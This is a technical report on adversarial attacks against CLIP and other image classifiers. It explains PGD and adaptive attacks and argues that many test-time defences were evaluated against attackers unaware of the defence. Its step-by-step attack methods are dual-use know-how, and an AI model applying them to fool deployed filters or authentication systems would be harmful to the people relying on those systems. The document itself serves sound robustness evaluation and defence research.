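# Gradient-based attacks on defences that leave model weights unchanged: what the attacker is assumed to know

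## Gradient attacks and defences that leave the weights alone

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, usually by changes too small for a person to notice. Much of the research uses image classifiers, where attacks take little compute and errors are easy to count. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which small change to each pixel increases its error most. Against an undefended model, changing pixels by 1 on the 0–255 brightness scale can be enough to make it misclassify the image.

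One response is to train the model further on such inputs, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. A weight-preserving defence instead uses only test-time operations, meaning anything a defender does to an input, or to the model's output or internal representation of it, while the model is in use. The underlying model is unchanged and is often a file that anyone can download. An attacker may therefore know the model completely without knowing anything about the defence, and many published robustness figures come from attacks computed with only that knowledge. Judging these figures requires understanding how the attacks work.

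### The attacker's problem

A classifier takes an input $x$, for an image a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score $z_i$ for each of $K$ classes. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. The usual measure of how wrong the answer is, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$:

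$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

The loss sits near zero when the model is confidently right and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring it down. The attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the input to push it up. The same procedure that gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight also gives its derivative with respect to each pixel, and the full list of those pixel derivatives is the input gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out:

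$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

A small step along this gradient lowers the score of the correct class and raises the others, with most of the increase going to wrong classes to which the model already assigns relatively high probability.

The attacker also works under a limit, since an unlimited one could simply swap the picture for another. The limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. In its commonest form, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain, no single pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$; a budget of 4/255 allows four steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The attacker's problem is then to find the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

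$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y)$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel and $x+\delta$ must still be a valid image. The attack has succeeded once the top class is anything other than $y$. The loss is only a stand-in for that event. "Right" and "wrong" flip from one to the other with no slope in between, so there is nothing to climb, whereas the loss has a slope almost everywhere.

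### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The crudest way to climb is a single jump: compute the gradient once at the original image and move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it works badly when the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with the update

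$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

In words:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the model forwards on the current image $x^t$ and backwards to get the gradient at every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move each pixel up or down by the step size $\alpha$. Under a per-pixel budget this is the steepest direction available, because every pixel has its own allowance and there is no reason to leave any of it unused.
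4. Apply the projection $\Pi$: put any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the nearest permitted one, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps. "PGD-10" means ten.

Take a pixel that starts at brightness 100, with a budget of 4 and a step of 3. The first step moves it to 103. The second would take it to 106, and the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient then changes sign, the third step brings it down to 101. (The word "descent" is a leftover from the optimisation literature, where one minimises; the attacker is going uphill.)

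Early evidence suggested that PGD was close to the strongest possible gradient attack. Mądry's group restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at quite different perturbations, but their final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that a network able to resist PGD would resist every attack that uses gradients alone, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The experiments covered ordinary and adversarially trained networks for small images (handwritten digits and the ten-class CIFAR-10 set). They did not cover networks behind a filter or a random transformation, where the loss surface can be very different.

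PGD can fail even on plain networks. Croce and Hein traced many of these failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, APGD, starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent updates have raised the loss, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack, their standard set of test attacks, combines two versions of APGD that use different losses with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

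### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack, so it depends on which attack is used. A defender would like to know the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error, but there are too many possible changes to try them all. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with a budget of 1/255 nearly every value can go up, go down or stay the same, which gives roughly $3^{150528}$ candidates. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

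A successful attack shows that the defence fails on an image by finding a harmful change to it. A failed attack is inconclusive, because a stronger one may still find an adversarial example within the budget. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) starts from this point. The images that survive include both the truly robust ones and those for which the attack missed an adversarial example, so measured robustness is at least as high as true robustness.

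Suppose 600 of 1,000 images survive PGD, which puts an upper bound of 60% on robust accuracy. If a second attack breaks 150 of those 600, the bound drops to 45%. If the second attack is weak and leaves 800 images unbroken when run alone, the bound is still at most 60%, because PGD has already broken 400 images. Further attacks can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged. Random defences complicate the count, since the same image may pass on one random draw and fail on the next. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) warns that the upper bound from a sub-optimal attack may give a false sense of security.

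Croce and Hein show how loose the bound can be. They took a published CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so large that the softmax put almost all the probability on one class. With $p_y$ near 1 and every other $p_i$ near 0, both terms of the gradient formula above are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change which class scores highest, so the rescaled model makes the same decision on every image and is exactly as vulnerable as the original. Yet PGD worked on the rescaled model, and the measured robust accuracy fell.

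Tests on other models gave similar results. When AutoAttack was run on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was below the published value in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. Defences with such proofs exist, though in 2020 they could not match the measured robustness of adversarial training against large perturbations on CIFAR-10.

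Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because to claim robustness is to claim that no attack works, while tests can only show that certain attacks failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into those attacks.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Many recent defences that leave the weights unchanged protect CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into embeddings, lists of numbers in a shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, making the embeddings of matching images and texts more similar and those of mismatched ones less similar.

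To classify, the user writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns these into embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_K$ and the image encoder turns the picture into $v$. The score of each class is the cosine of the angle between picture and text, and a softmax again yields probabilities:

$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\|v\|\,\|t_k\|}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

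The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01 by default, so a class whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times its probability. The user's text, once embedded, in effect forms a linear classifier on top of the image encoder. Classification is "zero-shot" here in the sense that new classes need new text but no training.

Hardly anything changes for the attacker. The values $s_k/\tau$ replace the scores $z_k$, the text embeddings stay constant, and the gradient runs back through the image encoder to the pixels. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compiles a comparison in which ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy from 83.9% to 0.7% on a set of food photographs and from 87.4% to 1.0% on pets.

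### Why not retrain?

Cost is the first obstacle. The largest vision transformer in the original CLIP work took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, equivalent to more than eight years on one. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) observe in *R-TPT* that most deployers cannot afford such training and pick from a small range of open versions, which also makes it easier for an attacker to obtain a copy.

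Adversarial fine-tuning continues training a finished CLIP on attacked images. This takes far less compute than training from scratch, but it still requires running an attack inside the training loop, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. In Fu and Zhang's table, the fine-tuned model TeCoA correctly classifies 30.0% of unattacked food photographs, compared with 83.9% for the original CLIP. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, accuracy falls from 85.7% to 71.7%. FARE, which is trained to keep its embeddings close to the original ones, scores 55.3% on food. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, add that fine-tuned versions beat the original on clean images from the dataset used for fine-tuning but do worse on other datasets, which they interpret as overfitting. This makes fine-tuning poorly suited to someone who chose CLIP because it handles almost any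 set of classes.

Defences that leave the weights alone add time to the processing of every image. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports about 3.4 milliseconds per image for plain CLIP, 5.4 for averaging over a few transformed copies, and 176 for tuning the text prompt for each image. The nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues examined multiplied inference time by between 2 and 518.

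### What the defences change

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, divide CLIP's test-time defences into prompt-based, counterattack and feature-correction methods, while Fu and Zhang classify defences by whether anything is trained and when. For planning or judging an attack, it is more useful to know what the defence changes between the input pixels and the model's answer, because the attacker has to compute the gradient through that change.

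- Fixed input transformations apply the same operation to every image. A low-pass filter, for example, smooths away the fine detail in which much of a perturbation may sit.
- Random transformations draw a new operation each time, as when the defender adds fresh noise to the image before classifying it.
- Purification by optimisation searches, for each input, for a correction that improves some objective. Hedge Defense runs 20 steps of PGD on the incoming image to raise the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that a wrong answer gives way more easily than a right one; the test-time counterattack of Xing and colleagues is a relative of it for CLIP.
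- Purification by a generative model uses a second network that has learned what ordinary images look like. Adaptive Denoising Purification adds noise to the input and then moves it, over several steps, towards images that its network finds likely.
- Averaging over several views classifies a number of altered copies and combines the answers, as in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021), where the copies are fixed crops and flips.
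- Correction of the embedding leaves the pixels alone and edits what the encoder produces. One version of the method that Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, propose moves the image embedding towards that of the contentless text "a photo of a."
- Tuning of the text prompt changes the other side of CLIP's comparison. Sheng and colleagues adjust the prompt for each image until the model gives confident answers on altered copies of it, then average those answers with more weight on copies that resemble one another.

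Real defences mix these freely. Malik and colleagues make $M$ noisy copies of an image, average their embeddings into an anchor $v_{\text{anc}}$, and replace the original embedding $v$ with

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\,(v_{\text{anc}} - v)$$

where $\alpha$ is now the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 1$ the result is the plain average; a larger value carries the embedding past the anchor, further from where the attacker left it. That is random transformation, averaging and embedding correction in one line, and the method also has a gate, a measurement and threshold that determine whether to apply the correction at all.

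Prompt tuning is a borderline case. This report groups it with the weight-preserving defences because both encoders keep their trained weights, so an attacker who downloaded them still has the right ones. Fu and Zhang class it with methods that update the model's parameters, and the prompt does consist of adjustable numbers.

Other defences adapt the weights themselves. Some take gradient steps on the network's parameters for each test input or batch, and others recompute its normalisation statistics, the running averages it uses to rescale its internal signals. Croce and colleagues group these under "model adaptation", together with methods that only add offsets to a frozen network's activations. Offsets leave the attacker's downloaded copy of the network accurate but incomplete, whereas changing the weights means that the copy no longer matches the network that classifies the image. If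 the updates draw on a batch or carry over from earlier inputs, the classification of one image also depends on other people's images.

When a defence leaves the weights alone, an attacker who knows the original model lacks only the operation around it. Write $T$ for a defence that alters the image and $f$ for the underlying model. The deployed system computes $f(T(x))$, and the attacker can aim PGD at either function. A defence-unaware attack increases the loss of $f$ and succeeds only if the resulting image still fools the model after $T$ is applied. An adaptive attack increases the loss of $f(T(\cdot))$, which requires gradients through $T$, a differentiable stand-in where $T$ has none (BPDA), or an average over many draws where $T$ is random (EOT). The robustness figures in Malik and colleagues' main comparison come from perturbations computed on $f$ before the defence acts, so the bound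 they give is loose if those perturbations are weak against $f(T(\cdot))$.

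## Stating what the attacker knows

An attacker needs knowledge of the test-time operation $T$ to run PGD on the defended system $f(T(\cdot))$, so a robustness figure means little unless the evaluator states how much the attacker knew about $T$. Papers often summarise this in one word. "White-box" suggests that the attacker sees everything, "black-box" that the attacker sees only the system's answers, and "grey-box" covers anything in between. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine published defences and complained that authors used the same word for different assumptions. They listed what an attacker might or might not know instead of defining the terms again.

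### What can be secret

Their list has four entries:

- the model's architecture and weights;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- the random choices made at test time, where the attacker may know the values themselves or only the distribution they come from;
- query access, which matters when the weights are secret: whether the attacker may send inputs to the system, and whether scores or only the top label come back.

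The defence's own algorithm does not appear. The "white-box" attacker of Athalye and colleagues has the network, its weights and the defence, and lacks only the outcomes of the random draws. For a defence made of test-time operations the list has to be longer, because these operations are exactly what a defender might hope to hide:

- Existence and algorithm. The attacker may not know that there is a defence, or may not know whether it adds noise, compresses the image or runs an optimisation.
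- Settings, such as the strength of the noise, the number of optimisation steps or the threshold of a gate.
- A key, meaning a value that the defender draws once from a large set and keeps, and that selects one version of the operation out of many.
- Extra models and data. Image quilting, one of the nine defences' methods, rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. After correspondence with its designers, Athalye and colleagues noted that it may be stronger against someone who lacks complete information about the quilting process.
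- Control over other inputs. Some defences process a whole batch of images together, and Croce and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can influence one image in the batch from one who can influence all of them.

The details a defence keeps secret differ in how many possibilities they leave open. There are few published algorithms, and a sensible noise strength lies in a narrow range, since too little noise does nothing and too much ruins clean accuracy. A key can have as many possible values as the designer likes. A full-knowledge attacker knows the weights and every test-time operation, but not the outcomes of future random draws. A partial-knowledge attacker knows the weights but lacks some information about the defence. The label "partial-knowledge" is as vague as "grey-box" unless the evaluator names the missing information.

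Computing power is deliberately left off the list. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on it, because a defence that takes ten seconds per image to break is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the attacks succeed equally often. A cap of ten PGD steps is therefore a limit of the test and not an assumption about what the attacker knows.

### Three objectives

The attacker's knowledge determines which problem there is to solve. With the model written out inside the loss, the three cases are

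$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unaware:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\\
\text{informed:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\\
\text{averaged:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R}\Big[L\big(f(T_r(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The informed objective suits a fixed operation that the attacker knows completely. In the averaged objective, $r$ stands for whatever the attacker cannot know. Each value of $r$ gives one version of the operation, $T_r$, the distribution $R$ describes how likely each version is, and the attacker looks for a single perturbation that does well across them. (Where a defence edits the embedding or the prompt and leaves the pixels alone, the whole defended system takes the place of $f(T(\cdot))$.)

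The same formula covers fresh randomness and a fixed key, but the attacker's options differ. When the defender draws new noise for every input, nothing learned about one draw helps with the next, though the attacker can resubmit the same image until a draw lets the attack succeed. With a fixed key, resubmitting gains nothing, but the system's answers may gradually reveal the key, and an attacker who has it can use the informed objective from then on.

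An evaluation of a random defence can easily stop short of averaging over all the defence's random choices. In an early example, Xie and colleagues (2018) resized and padded each image at random. According to Athalye and colleagues, they tested this defence with attacks on the original classifier, on one fixed pattern of resizing and padding, and on a small set of patterns, but dismissed averaging over more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye's group broke the defence by sampling from the whole distribution of patterns.

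### An example with two numbers

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Its score is $2a+b$, and it outputs "positive" when the score is above 0. The input is $(0.3, 0)$, the correct answer is "positive", and the score is 0.6. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.25 and wants a score below 0. The defence replaces $(a, b)$ with $(a-b, b)$ before passing it to the classifier. This leaves the original input unchanged because $b$ is 0.

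An attacker who doesn't know about the defence computes the gradient of $2a+b$, which is $(2, 1)$, and lowers both numbers as far as the budget allows. The altered input is $(0.05, -0.25)$, which scores −0.15 without the defence, so the attack works on the underlying model. But the defence changes this input to $(0.30, -0.25)$, which scores 0.35, so the classifier answers correctly and the evaluator counts a success for the defence.

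An attacker who knows the defence works out the defended score, $2(a-b)+b = 2a-b$. Its gradient is $(2, -1)$, so this attacker lowers $a$ and raises $b$. The defence turns the altered input $(0.05, 0.25)$ into $(-0.20, 0.25)$, and the score is −0.15.

| Change to $(a, b)$ | Undefended score | Defended score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| (−0.25, +0.25) | 0.35 | −0.15 |

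The defence only reversed the effect of $b$. With or without it, the best attack lowers the score by three times the budget, so any budget above 0.2 breaks the classifier. The unaware attack lowers the defended score by only the budget itself, so the defence appears to hold up to a budget of 0.6, three times the true limit. The measured gain came from the attacker not knowing about the defence, and the classifier is no more robust on this input than it was before.

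A real secret would give slightly more protection. Suppose the defender tosses a coin once to decide whether to use this defence, and the attacker knows about the coin but not how it landed. The score is now either $2a+b$ or $2a-b$, and with a budget of 0.25 no single change makes both negative. The average loss is highest when $b$ is at one end of its range. There the altered input defeats one version but not the other, so the attack succeeds half the time. To be sure of succeeding in one attempt, the attacker has to push $a$ below 0, which takes a budget above 0.3. However, two attempts are enough at a budget of 0.25, and the protection disappears if the attacker learns how the coin landed.

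### How the CLIP papers word it

Xing and colleagues evaluate their counterattack against an attacker who has CLIP's weights and can compute its gradients, but who cannot see "the test-time operations made by the end user". This corresponds to the unaware objective. The limit on the attacker's knowledge is easy to miss because the caption to their main results mentions only knowledge of the deployed model's weights and gradients, where "deployed model" means CLIP without the counterattack. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get round test-time defences, and their appendix gives an informed objective for what they call the worst scenario, in which the attacker also knows the counterattack.

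The fullest statement of what the attacker knows is in an appendix to *ReACT-CLIP* (August 2026). Malik and colleagues assume an attacker who has white-box access to the frozen encoder but is "oblivious to the test-time defense". The attacker knows the weights, the prompt templates and the class names, but does not know whether a defence will run, or its noise scales, number of noisy copies, correction strength or gate threshold. Malik and colleagues call this the established threat model for training-free CLIP defences and name six earlier papers that use it, including those by Xing and colleagues and by Sheng and colleagues.

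A shared convention lets readers compare results across papers, but the comparison ranks defences only by how well they withstand an attack aimed at plain CLIP. An adaptive attack could reverse the ranking, because a defence that holds up well against plain CLIP's gradients may be quite easy to attack once the attacker differentiates through the defence itself.

Running more attacks of the same kind doesn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Malik and colleagues use PGD with 10 and with 100 steps, an attack with a different loss, and AutoAttack, all aimed at undefended CLIP. The longer and more varied attacks only check how well an attacker who is unaware of the defence has optimised against the undefended model.

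*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which adds counter-noise to the image, defines the attack with a formula in which the attacker maximises the loss of plain CLIP. Its survey of attacks describes white-box attacks as exploiting "full network knowledge" and lists adaptive attacks as a separate class. "White-box" here means that the attacker knows the network, but not necessarily the defence. The formula is more informative than the label, and the same check works for other papers. If the loss that the attacker maximises doesn't include the test-time operation, the attack is defence-unaware, whatever it is called.

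Hiding part of a CLIP system from the attacker had a precedent. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained robust text prompts for CLIP and, as Xing and colleagues describe it, assumed that the attacker had the model but not the prompts in use. The gradient depends on the prompts, so the attacker has to substitute others, perhaps the standard "a photo of a dog", and hope that the resulting perturbation also works against the real prompts. This hides less from the attacker than the later papers do. The attacker knows how the whole system computes its answer and lacks only one set of values in it, whereas an attacker unaware of a test-time defence is wrong about the computation itself.

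Croce and colleagues use the phrase "full white-box access" for a much stronger attacker, who knows about the test-time optimisation and has the parameters of the classifier and every auxiliary model, but not the state of the random number generator. If a defence relies on a fixed collection of extra images, the attacker may have those too, or may otherwise try to infer the distribution they come from. In some tests, the group also fixed the random seed to see whether a defence's effect came from its optimisation or its randomness. They followed each defence's own threat model where the paper or code clearly defined one. Like "white-box", "adaptive" has different meanings in different papers. Croce and colleagues use it in their title to describe defences that optimise at test time, while Athalye and colleagues use it for attacks designed around a particular defence.

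### Grades of knowledge: the SHIELD re-evaluation

A paper can also test the same defence against several attackers. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, which re-evaluates a defence that several of them had helped to design. SHIELD compresses patches of the image at JPEG quality levels chosen at random from four, and four classifiers then vote. Its designers had retrained those classifiers on compressed images, so SHIELD does change the weights, but the re-evaluation matters here because it separates knowledge of the weights from knowledge of the defence.

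The group attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 16 brightness levels. Each attack targeted the class to which the attacked model assigned the lowest probability. SHIELD classified 63.3% of the photographs correctly when they were not attacked.

| Name in the paper | Weights the attacker has | Defence and its settings | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
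| White-box | all four classifiers | known | 1.7% |
| Weak grey-box | one of the four | known | 20.3% |
| Moderate grey-box | none; trains four substitutes | known | 21.4% |
| Strong grey-box (the original SHIELD test) | none; uses an outside model | unknown | 38.1% |

"Weak" and "strong" refer to the restrictions on the attacker. An attacker who knew the defence but had none of its weights reduced accuracy almost as much as an attacker with one of the four real classifiers. Accuracy fell from 38.1% to 21.4% when the attacker knew the defence, but knowing the defence does not explain the whole drop, because that attacker also had four substitute models. The fairer comparison with 38.1% is the 30.3% accuracy against an attacker with a single substitute trained on compressed images.

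The attacker's goal also matters. The white-box attack forced the chosen class on 64.3% of the photographs. Neither of the attackers without weights forced it on any photograph, though they caused hundreds of other errors. Cornelius and colleagues point out that in a login system this could be the difference between being taken for some authorised user and being taken for a specific one.

None of the four rows describes the attacker in the CLIP papers, who has all of the weights and knows nothing about the defence. The SHIELD settings can be ordered from white to dark grey because every attacker in them who has the weights also knows the defence. But knowledge of the weights and knowledge of the defence are separate, and a single scale from white to black cannot represent both. Cornelius's group can therefore write "gray-box" and Malik's group "white-box" for two attackers who are equally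 ignorant of the defence.

The re-evaluation also revealed an accidental case similar to the two-number example. Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images failed against the public SHIELD code but worked on another implementation with the same compression and model parameters. He traced the difference to a central crop, which the original code applied to every image at test time and the original attacks had not taken into account. With the crop switched off, the images fooled the system. Further experiments showed that the crop accounted for a significant part of SHIELD's reported robustness. Nobody had meant the crop to be secret, but an evaluator with complete access to the code can unknowingly become a partial-knowledge attacker by leaving one operation out of the attack.

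### The case for assuming secrecy

Malik and colleagues defend their assumption by saying that, in practice, attackers can download the open model but don't know what an individual user has added to it. This argument has some merit. Many people use the same public CLIP file, and any of them can put a private step in front of it on their own server without training anything. Someone who posts an altered image online, hoping that other people's filters will misclassify it, can't tailor the image to systems they have never seen. If a setting leaks, the defender can change it within minutes, but can't change a model's weights that quickly.

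Cornelius and colleagues, who test against a stronger attacker, concede that attackers typically lack full information in practice, and that one who has it may already control the defender's system. They study the full-knowledge case to see how the defence performs in the most hostile situation. How often real attackers lack the relevant knowledge is an empirical question.

Malik's group also see a kind of symmetry in their setting, since the attacker doesn't know the defence's settings and the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget. They use this as a reason to correct each image by a different amount, and it is a good one. It is a weaker reason to trust the robustness figure, because the two sides do not stay equally ignorant.

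### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key had to be secret. Too many people handle the equipment and manuals for a design to stay hidden, and a compromised design takes longer to replace than a key. Security engineers have since assumed, as a working rule, that the attacker knows the method, and they put whatever secrecy is needed into a value that is hard to guess and easy to change.

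The oblivious attacker in the CLIP papers breaks this rule, because the method itself is the secret. But Cornelius and colleagues observe that known defences, like known architectures, are few enough for an attacker to try them all. They were discussing JPEG compression, but the point also applies to CLIP. The main comparison in *ReACT-CLIP* covers eight test-time defences, including the paper's own. An attacker with a copy of CLIP could prepare one image against each, or treat the choice of defence as the unknown $r$ and average over all eight.

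The settings may not add much to the attacker's search. Malik and colleagues published their code and use one configuration for all datasets and attack budgets. They reasonably present this as an advantage, but the less tuning a defence needs, the easier its settings are to guess. A user who installs this defence as published has no secret settings.

Hiding the existence of the defence also requires that the attacker cannot see the system's answers. Athalye and colleagues hold that a compelling threat model should allow at least query access, along with knowledge of the architecture and the training algorithm. An attacker with an exact copy of the underlying model may need only one query to suspect a defence. If the system correctly classifies an image that the copy misclassifies, the two evidently differ, and the attacker has reason to look for a test-time operation. This query would reveal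 the difference even if a gate left ordinary images untouched and so hid the defence from ordinary queries.

The unaware attack still has some use. Athalye and colleagues call the entirely oblivious adversary an "unrealistic" threat model, yet they used one against LID, a proposed detector of adversarial examples. LID missed high-confidence adversarial examples computed on the original classifier alone, so they did not need to design a cleverer attack. A defence's failure against an attacker this weak is much more informative than its success.

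### Who moves last

What the attacker knows also depends on when the attack is built. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has completely specified the defence. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the attacker must be allowed to respond to the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to evaluation on test data because it comes at the end, and a designer who adjusts the defence in response to it has to run a new one.

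Let $A(T, \delta)$ be the accuracy of defence $T$ under attack $\delta$. The defender wants it high and the attacker wants it low, and whoever chooses second can respond to the other's choice:

$$\max_T \min_\delta A(T, \delta) \;\le\; \min_\delta \max_T A(T, \delta)$$

The attacker moves last on the left, and the defender moves last on the right. Neither does worse by moving last. In the two-number example, the change (−0.25, −0.25) fails only because the attacker committed to it before taking the defence into account.

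An evaluation with defence-unaware attacks can give the defender the advantage of tuning against a known attack. Malik and colleagues set the strength of their correction by generating adversarial images against plain CLIP on one dataset at four budgets and choosing the noise scale that gave the highest defended accuracy at each. They then used the resulting rule unchanged on all the other datasets. Xing and colleagues chose their gate's threshold from clean images alone, but used two counterattack steps against a budget of 1/255 and five against 4/255, so in their tests the defender in effect knew how strong the attack would be. Tuning on a known attack is a normal way to develop a method. In deployment, though, the defender publishes or installs a fixed system, and the attacker can study it for as long as it runs.

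Test-time operations are easy to alter, so a defender can respond by changing them again. Doing so often enough might keep an attacker permanently out of date. The defender would have to notice the attack or change the operation on a schedule, and would need versions different enough that a perturbation made for one fails on the next. Those versions function as keys, so the evaluator should test them as keys, against an attacker who knows the whole set and averages over it.

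Anyone making a claim about a defence must state what the attacker knew. Athalye and colleagues suggest claims such as 90% accuracy within a per-pixel budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. For a weight-preserving defence, it is clearer to say that the attacker knows the weights, the algorithm and all settings, but not the random draws. To show how much secrecy helps, the defender can also report accuracy against an attacker who lacks one named item, such as the key. The informed attacker can always try the uninformed attack as well, so the first figure should count an image as broken if either attack succeeds on it. The gap between the two figures then estimates how much accuracy the defence would lose if the secret leaked.

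## Reading a result measured against an attacker who ignores the defence

A result measured against an attacker who ignores the defence is informative if the reader knows how the evaluators produced it. Test-time counterattack (TTC), which Xing and colleagues presented in 2025 as the first test-time defence for CLIP, is a good example to work through because several later papers reused its datasets, attack and assumption about the attacker.

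### How the counterattack works

TTC attacks the incoming image a second time. The user doesn't know the right answer, so there is no label to steer by. The counterattack simply pushes the image away from wherever CLIP has placed it. Write $E(x)$ for the embedding that CLIP's image encoder gives the incoming image $x$. The procedure is:

1. Draw random noise $\delta_0$, with each pixel's value anywhere between −4/255 and 4/255.
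2. Add it to the image and measure how far the embedding moves, relative to its length:

$$\rho = \frac{\|E(x+\delta_0) - E(x)\|}{\|E(x)\|}$$

3. If $\rho$ is 0.2 or more, stop and classify the noisy image.
4. Otherwise take a few PGD steps from $\delta_0$ that increase $\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|$, with no pixel moving by more than 4/255.
5. Average the initial noise and the perturbation after each step, giving step $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{2j}$, and classify the image with that average added.

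With two steps, the weights are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, so the last step determines most of the result. The second and third steps form the gate, which is meant to protect clean images. Against an attack of 1/255, the counterattack may change each pixel by up to four times as much as the attacker did.

### False stability

The gate relies on a measurement by Xing and colleagues, who added random noise to 100 images from each of their 16 datasets, before and after attacking them with PGD. The embeddings of clean images moved steadily further as the noise grew, but those of attacked images moved unusually little under weak noise and disproportionately far under strong noise. The group calls this "false stability" and describes the attacked image as trapped in a "toxic surrounding" that the encoder can move it out of.

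They also offer a theoretical explanation. For weak noise $n$, the embedding shifts by about $\|J(x)\,n\|$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. PGD has moved the image along the direction to which the encoder responds most strongly, and random noise has almost no component in that direction, so they conclude that noise shifts the embedding of the attacked image less. This doesn't follow, because random noise has almost no component along any single direction in a space of 150,528 pixel values, whether the image is clean or attacked. They give no reason why the response in all the other directions should shrink, so their measurement is better support than the theory.

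But the measurement covers only images that PGD made by maximising the loss of plain CLIP. An adversarial image does not have to be stable under noise, and an attacker who knows about the gate can take it into account.

### The averages and what goes into them

The 16 datasets range from everyday objects, pets and food to satellite photographs and scans of lymph-node tissue. Xing and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD against plain CLIP and passed the resulting images through each defence. They had to adapt the older defences to CLIP themselves. Anti-adversary alters the image to strengthen the answer CLIP currently favours. Hedge Defense was designed for adversarially trained models, which plain CLIP is not. Xing and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models, including PMG-AFT, which uses the original CLIP to guide fine-tuning.

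| Average accuracy over 16 datasets | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 4/255 | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 2.70% | 0.09% | 61.51% |
| Random noise alone | 3.86% | 0.06% | 61.61% |
| Anti-adversary | 12.01% | 0.53% | about 57.3% |
| Hedge Defense | 13.81% | 1.19% | 56.62% |
| Averaging over crops and flips | 33.28% | 7.79% | 61.79% |
| TTC | 39.17% | 20.63% | 59.75% or 55.99% |
| FARE (fine-tuned at 1/255) | 20.00% | 1.50% | 51.02% |
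| PMG-AFT (fine-tuned at 1/255) | 28.76% | 7.03% | 42.30% |

TTC has two clean accuracies because Xing and colleagues raised the number of counterattack steps from two to five for the larger attack. The five-step version lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points. They recommend no more than three steps when the strength of the attack is unknown.

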